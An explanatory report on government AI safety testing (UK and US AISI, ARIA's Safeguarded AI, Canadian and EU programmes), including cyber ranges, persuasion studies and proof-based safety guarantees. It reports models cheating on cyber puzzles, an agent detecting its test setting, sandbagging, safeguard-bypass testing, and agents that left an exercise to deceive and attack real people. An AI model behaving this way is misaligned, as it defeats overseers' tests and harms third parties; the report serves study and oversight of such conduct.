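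Companies that give governments access to their models get free testing by specialists and advice that draws on classified knowledge, among other benefits, which helps explain why voluntary access has lasted. Voluntary access is least dependable when a developer expects a bad result or is in a hurry, and critics have questioned whether government testing should depend on it.

### A joint test in late 2024

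The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Their first published joint test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024.

Anthropic gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes access to the model before its release. The institutes then ran what MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes as "separate but complementary tests", covering biology, cyber attacks, software development and safeguards. Working in parallel lets two teams with different methods examine the same model, but if their results differ, it is harder to tell whether the difference comes from the model or the methods.

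A language model on its own only produces text, so for some tests the examiners first had to turn it into an *agent*. They connected it to software that ran the commands it wrote, showed it the output and prompted it for the next step, until it finished the task or reached a limit. The design of this software affects the score, since a model with poor tools may fail a task it could otherwise complete.

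The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes an appendix on how the American team developed a language model to judge the answers in the safeguard tests. An automated judge can grade far more answers than a person can, but its errors can distort the result. Suppose a model gives forbidden help in 10% of attempts, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not an answer gives such help. Out of 100 answers, the judge would on average correctly flag 9.5 and wrongly flag another 4.5, for a measured rate of 14%.

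In biology, the institutes published only the American results. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* highlights how well the model did on research tasks when it could use specialist biology software. The Center, an advocacy group, also considered the safeguard results alarming. It wanted stronger government oversight, so it had a reason to stress the bad news, but a model's skill in biology is a greater concern if its safeguards are easy to get past.

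Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which accompanied the release, records the joint test and a separate assessment by METR, an independent evaluator. The institutes published their own account on 19 November, four weeks after the public started using the model. Examiners need time to write up results and agree on what is safe to publish, but in the meantime outsiders had to trust that the test had gone well enough. In December the institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1 model, which puts a disclaimer and a statement of limitations before the methods (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

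### Inspect

AISI wrote software for running tests, called Inspect, and released it as open source in April 2024. In Inspect, a test has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the attempts. A tester can keep the tasks and scoring rule but swap in a different model, or give the same model more tools. The software can also manage long conversations and use another model to score the attempts.

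AISI has steadily expanded Inspect. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in August 2025 it released a toolkit for running agents inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment. A later tool, Inspect Scout, helps examiners search transcripts of agents' work. Another AISI tool, optstop, calculates when to stop repeating a test. After 100 attempts, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points if a model solves a task about half the time, but only about 3 points if it solves the task 98% of the time. In the second case, the examiner could stop earlier and use the computing time for something else.

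AISI and independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI use Inspect. It is a public good that anyone can download, so no complete list of users exists. Using the same software makes it easier for one team to repeat another's test, which helps when a developer disputes a result.

### What AISI tests for

The British government's 2023 paper set out four priorities: misuse by criminals and other attackers, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of human control over AI systems. The table shows how AISI has turned these into tests.

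| Area | What AISI wants to know | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Can a model find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems? | Short puzzles with a hidden string of text to find, and attacks on simulated networks |
| Biology and chemistry | Could a model help someone do dangerous scientific work? | A 2026 study of whether coding agents can re-create published biology tools from limited information |
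| Autonomy | Could an agent act outside its operators' control? | RepliBench (2025), on abilities an agent would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench (2026), on breaking out of a sandbox |
| Safeguards | How well do a model's protections hold up against a determined user? | Attempts to get past refusals and monitoring systems |
| Persuasion | How far can a model change what people think or do? | Experiments in which thousands of people talk to a chatbot |

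In a safeguard test, examiners pose as users seeking help that the model should refuse. They record how much skill and time it takes to get that help, and whether one method works for many different requests. They can then report the weakness to the developer and test again after a fix. AISI has worked this way with Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems. This exposes a weakness in the defences, but the effort an attack takes also matters, because protection that takes an expert weeks to beat will still stop most people.

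AISI also tests protections that developers build into models during training. In October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and alter. Filtering dangerous material out of their training data worked well and did little damage to other abilities, but further training could sometimes undo the protection.

### The Zero Energy network

AISI has had to replace its cyber tests faster than its tests in any other area. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

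In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed.

The Zero Energy network imitated a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one did not. It had separate areas for ordinary office work, system management and research. Traffic between machines was encrypted or signed, and the network had software to detect attacks. The model started on a computer that could reach the network but had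 no login. AISI told it to take administrative control of the research area and gave it no further guidance.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of p has a p¹² chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, which is below 5% when p is below about 0.78. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least three times in four, though it does not prove that the model always would.

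GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. It is arguably more important than the success rate, because a model that can do original security research depends less on defenders making familiar mistakes.

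Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. No security team was watching, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no cloud services and lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pretend to be machines inside the network and skip a stage of the attack. However, AISI thought the models could do better with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide.

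The models' cyber safeguards were off. This is the right choice for a capability test, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model, but the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could do. Testing without safeguards also shows how much the terms of access matter. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, in a version that was not available to the public.

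AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly close to the second criterion, except that it had no defenders, but it provides much less evidence on the first because it was a single artificial network. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial of frontier models in defending government systems, which may give a better idea of how the models cope with real systems.

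### AI against trained persuaders

The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. The team, from AISI and the University of Oxford, registered its plans in advance and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional fundraisers, winners of an online persuasion tournament and debaters from world championships. The experts could prepare, and the debaters competed for bonuses of £1,000.

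In the first two experiments, talking to an AI system moved people's attitudes by about 14 percentage points more than a control conversation. The debaters also shifted attitudes, but by less. The researchers then gave a group of debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at important moments. They also tested an AI system that had to write short messages and reply at human speed.

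| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | n/a |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

The restricted system did about as well as the coached debaters, so most of the AI advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The researchers think the number of factual claims matters most. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This explanation is less certain, because the restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, and 13 averages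 are a small sample.

The volume of claims mattered more than their accuracy. People could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. This is worrying because it suggests that audiences may not learn to ignore unreliable chatbots.

The last experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The money was real, but it was a small windfall from the researchers. The canvassers also had to persuade by typing, which may not be their strongest skill.

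The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. A campaign would first have to get people to talk for 15 minutes, which may be harder than persuading them.

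### Behaviour outside the test

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. AISI has found that agents score higher when they are allowed to use more computing. For its February estimate of cyber progress, it allowed each attempt 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the lower limit, examiners might have concluded that the network was secure.

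When AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cyber puzzles, all of them sometimes cheated by using shortcuts or breaking explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A correct answer may therefore be weak evidence of the skill the puzzle was meant to measure, and examiners have to read the transcripts.

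A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI has studied ways to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, but those methods may not catch every case.

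Tests can easily miss rare behaviour, even when a model behaves the same way in and out of tests. If a model does something harmful in a fraction r of all tasks, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent test runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. A clean result in 300 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, a model that performs a million similar tasks a day would cause harm about 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of what people will ask the model to do, and running the same test more times does not correct an unrepresentative sample.

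In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, when some agents left the exercise and took action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same resources as a capable human attacker. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's explanation that the agents had no instructions to deceive anyone, but tried deception while looking for a way to finish a difficult task. Mistakes in the set-up had made some tasks look impossible, but this only partly explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

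If the internet had been switched off, the models could have completed the exercise without anyone discovering this behaviour. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment and built simulations to look for similar attacks. In September it reported that, in these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models.

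## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and the search for mathematical guarantees, from 2024

In 2024 ARIA, later a partner in the Alignment Project, started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to look for stronger evidence of safety than tests like AISI's can give. The idea was to accept an AI system's proposed action only if it came with a computer-checkable mathematical argument that the action met a stated safety requirement. ARIA first planned to try this on physical systems such as electricity grids. Since late 2025 it has concentrated on tools for writing and checking proofs, and on using them to make software secure.

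### The case for guarantees

David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, designed the programme and became its first director, in much the same role as a DARPA programme manager. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argues that neither a fixed set of test questions nor *red-teaming*, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, covers everything users might do. Users also build models into larger systems that call them repeatedly, which multiplies the situations testers would have to cover.

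Dalrymple wanted a statement of this form instead:

for every condition C in the set I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p

Here C is a possible state of the system's environment, I is the set of states that the system's designers consider plausible, and p is an agreed limit. The set may be infinite, so nobody could test every case, but a proof can cover them all. For example, a short proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even, though nobody could add up every pair.

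*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of approaches its name. The 17 people who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, and Alessandro Abate, who leads one of the programme's projects at Oxford.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world changes, including how it responds to the AI system. People have to be able to read and audit it, because everything else depends on it. The model can express uncertainty as exact odds when they are known, as with a fair die, or as a range of odds when they aren't.

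A *safety specification* defines which outcomes count as harmful and how likely they are allowed to be. In Dalrymple's example, an AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Without the comparison to doing nothing, the limit would also count accidents in which the controller played no part.

A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. The AI system that searches for a proof also produces a *proof certificate*, which a small, simple program can use to confirm the result. Checking a certificate is easier than finding a proof, just as a computer can multiply the factors of a very large number in a moment but may take years to find them. A powerful but untrusted AI system can therefore do the searching, as long as people trust the checker.

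Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a *gatekeeper*. It could certify a controller before anyone switched it on, or check each action just before it happened. In the second case, the verifier approves an action only if a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

### A worked example with a battery

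Suppose an AI system controls a 10 megawatt-hour (MWh) battery that supports the grid on a small island. If the battery runs out, the island loses power. The specification limits the chance of this to 1% over the next 24 hours.

In each hour of the world model, the charge falls by 1 MWh with probability q. Otherwise it rises by 1 MWh, or stays the same if the battery is full. The engineers do not know q, which varies with the weather, but they are confident it never exceeds one third.

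The certificate is a formula that gives each level of charge, s, a danger score:

V(s) = 1 / 2^s

An empty battery scores 1, and a full one scores 1/1,024. The checker has to confirm that the score does not tend to rise much. For a battery that is neither full nor empty, the average score one hour later is

q × V(s − 1) + (1 − q) × V(s + 1) = V(s) × (1/2 + 3q/2)

This is no higher than V(s) as long as q is at most one third. A full battery cannot gain charge, so its average score can rise, but by no more than 1/3,072 an hour. A standard theorem then gives

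probability of running out within T hours ≤ V(s) + T/3,072

For a full battery and 24 hours, the limit is 0.10% + 0.78%, or 0.88%, so the controller meets the specification. The checker needed only arithmetic and no simulation. A real certificate would be much harder to find, because it would have to cover thousands of variables and the neural network that makes the decisions.

Now suppose the price of electricity jumps and the AI system proposes selling 2 MWh immediately. That would leave 8 MWh in the battery and raise the bound to 1.17%, so the gatekeeper would reject the sale. It would accept a sale of 1 MWh, for which the bound is 0.98%. The bounds overestimate the risk. From a full battery, the exact worst case in this model is about 0.12%, so a certificate with a tighter bound might permit the larger sale and earn the island more money.

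The certificate's guarantee applies only to the model. If a winter storm raised q to one half, the real chance of a blackout over the day would be about 6.6%, even though the proof is correct. The proof also assumes that the charge meter is accurate, that the island never draws more power than the model allows, and that the computer runs the controller correctly. The specification covers only blackouts, so a fully charged battery could catch fire without violating it.

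### Who ARIA funded

The programme had three technical areas: tools and theory, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, run by independent researchers, small research organisations, and universities including Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Pisa and Tallinn. The projects were meant to define a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures relate and combine, which matters because models built by different people have to fit together. Dalrymple gives the example of an epidemic, in which a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham concerns supermartingale certificates, the family that includes the battery's danger score.

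Dalrymple expected the theorists to change course every quarter, or even every month, if a better problem appeared. ARIA would judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. This gave them much more freedom than a typical milestone contract.

ARIA funded software and user interfaces separately. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, gives a budget of £14.2 million for an expected three to six teams. ARIA would pay up to the full cost of each project. Another call invited economists, lawyers and other social scientists to study how the people affected by a system should decide what risks are acceptable.

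ARIA planned to give £18 million for machine learning work to a single non-profit organisation, which would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could certify. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, up to five teams received money for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. Dalrymple wanted the machine learning work to take place in a secure environment, under a board with a duty to put the benefits to humanity first, because a method for making AI systems obey any specification would also work for a harmful one. The tools, by contrast, were to be open source, and the applications teams could own what they made.

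The applications teams were supposed to show that people would use the programme's tools. ARIA had planned to recruit them last, but after feedback it moved their call forward so that users' needs could shape the tools. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams won places, two of them led from Oxford. In this early phase they gathered requirements and drafted models by hand. A few would then receive larger awards to build working systems.

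### Changes since launch

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought companies would probably soon develop most of the abilities the programme needed, so a specialised team would add much less. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed.

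This was a reasonable use of the public-good argument, since there is little point in paying for something that companies are about to produce anyway. But it meant that Britain did not get the secure, independently governed laboratory that Dalrymple had proposed, and the programme now depends more on models that AI companies control.

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications work. The nine teams could finish their existing projects, and ARIA would consider extensions for a few. The applications were meant to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a much safer channel than a general chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview says that faster progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA therefore wanted to focus on cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. Dalrymple became a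 technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

In May 2026 a new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, gave a further reason for the changes: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The original thesis had relied on such an agreement for its largest ambition. Dalrymple argued that rival developers might all agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and those systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. The new thesis puts more weight on making society resilient to AI that is already spreading.

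| Part | Original plan | Position since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and theory | A common language, proof checker and interface, mainly for physical systems under computer control | Larger, with the £18 million from machine learning; now also covers software, hardware and large groups of AI agents |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one secure non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Two to four full teams in fields such as energy, telecommunications or clinical trials | Mainly cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects; physical systems may follow |

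The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann describes the tools as fully funded, although some money for applications remains.

### The cybersecurity projects

Software suits this approach better than most things because people designed it and can write down exactly what it should do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that an attacker on a network can only send data to a program and exploit its responses, so a proof that rules out every unintended response leaves the attacker nothing to exploit. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that such software could withstand determined attacks, including on a helicopter with people on board. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive after the first change to Safeguarded AI.

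Each funded team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving that the software has certain security properties. A separate red team, which can watch this work, then spends a week trying to break in. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and agree a new target with ARIA. No organisation can be both builder and red team, a rule similar to the one DARPA set for GARD. The red team is also a good check on the proofs, because it can attack whatever the specification left out.

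ARIA offered each building team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million for 10 to 15 months, and expected it to employ only two to four technical people. Computing could take up to about £200,000 per cycle on average. Over eight cycles that would be £1.6 million, nearly half of the largest award and much more than a mathematics project would normally spend on computers. The funded projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used by millions of Android devices.

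Proofs about software do not cover every kind of attack. ARIA's call excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks of information, such as through a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of attacks. The router that AISI misconfigured in its Zero Energy test, for example, could remain a weakness even if all the software were correct.

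### Results from the funded teams

The most detailed result ARIA describes comes from the applications work, in which a team called SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team built mathematical models of how medicines move through those chains and identified places where a guaranteed AI system might help. It is now working with companies to build and test such systems. The interviews are useful evidence of demand, but they do not show that anyone can certify a controller for a real supply chain.

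The theorists have produced more technical work. Ammann's reading list includes *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead funded projects. A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability that assigns each state of a system a number, which never rises as the system settles down. Combining certificates for separate parts would help with systems too large to certify in one piece, such as a national grid. The list also includes *Neural model checking* (2024), which Giacobbe co-wrote and which uses neural networks as certificates.

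In May 2026 Ammann still described the common modelling language as a goal of the programme. Dalrymple had promised that the programme would end with an AI system that outperformed existing operations in at least one field, with a potential value of billions of pounds. Now that ARIA has dropped the larger applications awards, the cybersecurity teams will probably provide the first serious test. If they started in September 2026 as planned, they finished their first cycle in late October.

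### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The main objection is that a proof covers only a model, and nobody can model the world accurately enough for the proof to matter. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. The tool could not show that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash either, although the manufacturers have plenty of money and a strong reason to want such guarantees.

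Dickson thinks the AI risks people fear most are even harder to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, somebody would have to predict its effects on the human body. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the data would be just as difficult, since a map of one millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google years and filled 1.4 petabytes.

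Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model does not need to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The model must allow for everything the real system might do, but it may also allow for things that could never happen. Formal methods researchers call this a *sound overapproximation*. The battery model works this way, because it sets a limit on q without forecasting the weather.

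Dickson also thinks supporters are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, now the programme's science and technology lead, replies that the specification can include a probability of harm, so the promise is only to keep the risk below a stated level. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that some proposals are narrower than Dickson suggests. For example, engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, which requires modelling the machine rather than the human body.

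These replies address the demand for perfect accuracy, but they leave a harder problem. If a model allows for too many possibilities, some of them will be disasters, and no one will be able to prove the system safe. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce models that are both sound and useful. In the battery example, if the engineers could promise only that q was at most one half, the worst case would be 6.6%, and no certificate could bring it below 1%. They could instead buy a 25 MWh battery, which could not run out in 24 hours because it loses at most 1 MWh an hour. The guarantee would then hold for any q, but the island would have to pay for a much larger battery.

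Engineers can often add this kind of spare capacity to a power grid, but it is much harder to see what it would mean for a chatbot. In another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone would model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI system will not exploit it. Even a purely digital case can be too open-ended. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of proving that a program will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would have to describe every system the program might reach. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 position paper, answers that engineers should design important systems so that people can verify them. This is good advice for new infrastructure but less helpful for what already exists.

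Ammann also replies that a guaranteed system should have further protection in case its model is wrong. A *runtime monitor* compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to a backup if the two diverge. On the island, six hourly falls in a row would have a probability of at most 1 in 729 under the engineers' assumption. A monitor could treat such a run as a sign that the assumption had failed, while the battery still held 4 MWh. It would be less useful against a failure that gave no warning.

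The objection is convincing for biology, persuasion and other areas where nobody has a good theory of the whole system. Dalrymple partly accepted this from the start, since in his thesis he looked for applications that scientists already understood and could measure. The objection is much weaker for software, and Dickson supports using proofs to find faults in code. ARIA gave other reasons for moving to cybersecurity, but the move also brought the programme closer to the kind of guarantee that its critics find most plausible.

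### What AI-written proofs change

Cost used to be the main obstacle to proving software correct. According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. Few companies could afford this, and any later change to the code might require revising the proof.

AI systems can now do much of the work of writing and verifying programs. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which language models had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus, which is used with the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Models have become much better at writing proofs since then. This progress makes the programme considerably more feasible than it looked in 2024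 and explains why ARIA no longer saw a need to pay for its own proof-writing models.

Proof checking also removes one way for AI models to cheat. AISI found that models sometimes took shortcuts when solving cyber puzzles, and a program can pass a set of tests but still fail on other inputs. A proof has to cover every possible input, and the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Dalrymple therefore hopes AI companies will use the programme's open-source tools to train their next models.

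Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but thought the hardest work lay in the model and the specification. Better proof-writing does not settle that argument, because a specification can leave out something important. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Such omissions are much harder to spot in a specification for a power grid.

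As proofs become easier to produce, people will spend more of their time checking specifications and assumptions. Ammann's thesis sets aside part of the tools programme for this, including software that looks for hidden assumptions and shows users unexpected cases that a specification would allow. It also lists a problem Dickson had raised, which is how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them and not to a slightly different one. Whether a 1% risk of a blackout is acceptable to the islanders is also not something that can be settled by proof.

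The programme also depends to some extent on the alignment research it was meant to supplement. Ammann wants AI systems to help write the world models as well as the proofs, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A checker will catch a false proof from an untrustworthy model, but it will not detect an error in the assumptions the same model helped to write, such as a limit on q of one third when the weather records support one half.

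## Programmes in Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific, from 2024

Several other governments started AI safety programmes in 2024 and 2025, mostly with less money than Britain, and they divided the work differently. Canada set aside just over half of its new institute's first budget for research that academics propose. The European Union (EU) hired outside specialists to build tests for the officials who enforce its AI law. Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia have done much of their published testing jointly, through an international network that also includes Britain and the United States.

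### Canada's two research streams

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The institute supports two streams of research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that has helped to run Canada's national AI strategy since 2017, manages one stream, which has C$27 million of federal money for research that academics propose. In the other, the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, leads projects for the government, as the council explained in CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

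This puts a charity between ministers and researchers. The government decides how much to spend, while two academics, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, direct the programme. They said in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) that they would begin with current and emerging risks, not the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. Their remit is still broad, ranging from discrimination and deepfakes to the loss of human control over autonomous systems.

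CIFAR's first ten grants were each worth C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A team that hired two would have little left for computing. Yoshua Bengio leads one of the projects, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others concern foreign interference and models that memorise private information (iNFOnews, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*).

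*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme put C$2.4 million into 12 projects in 2025. At that rate the C$27 million would last more than a decade, although new programmes often spend slowly at first. Eight of the 2026 projects are on social effects, with topics such as Indigenous control of data and the certification of AI systems for professional work (CIFAR). CIFAR also committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the British-led Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Australia contributes to the same fund.

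The Canadian institute has published findings from an international test of how AI models behave in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers checked models' answers in Cantonese. The models were about as likely to give an unacceptable answer in English as in Cantonese. The bigger problem was that the language model grading the answers accepted encouragement of wrongdoing as long as the answer gave no detailed steps. Some prompts also failed as tests because they depended on local law. One concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016.

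According to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026), the government promised more than C$200 million in June 2026 to the Canadian institute and three academic AI institutes, Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute. That October, Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain during a ministerial visit to London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

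### Tests for a European regulator

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike AISI, it has legal powers over developers. Under the AI Act, it can monitor whether they follow the rules and evaluate their general-purpose models. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict access to a model, according to its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. To use these powers, the office needs tests that it can run and defend.

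The European Commission's AI Office has some technical staff of its own. It has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In 2025, the office invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million to provide specialist help, funded by the Digital Europe Programme. Bids were due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

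The office divided the work into six contracts, called lots. Five each cover one kind of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. The LessWrong forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the weapons and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each and the cyber lot at €2 million.

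The contractors for these five lots first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how an AI system could contribute to the harm and what level of risk is too high. They then adapt existing evaluation tools and build new ones, which the European Commission keeps private. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the weapons lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply benchmarks, descriptions of possible threats, and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026), which will develop the biological tests, names SaferAI and GovAI among the other members. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar work from the US center, so two governments are now buying tests from the same small group of specialists.

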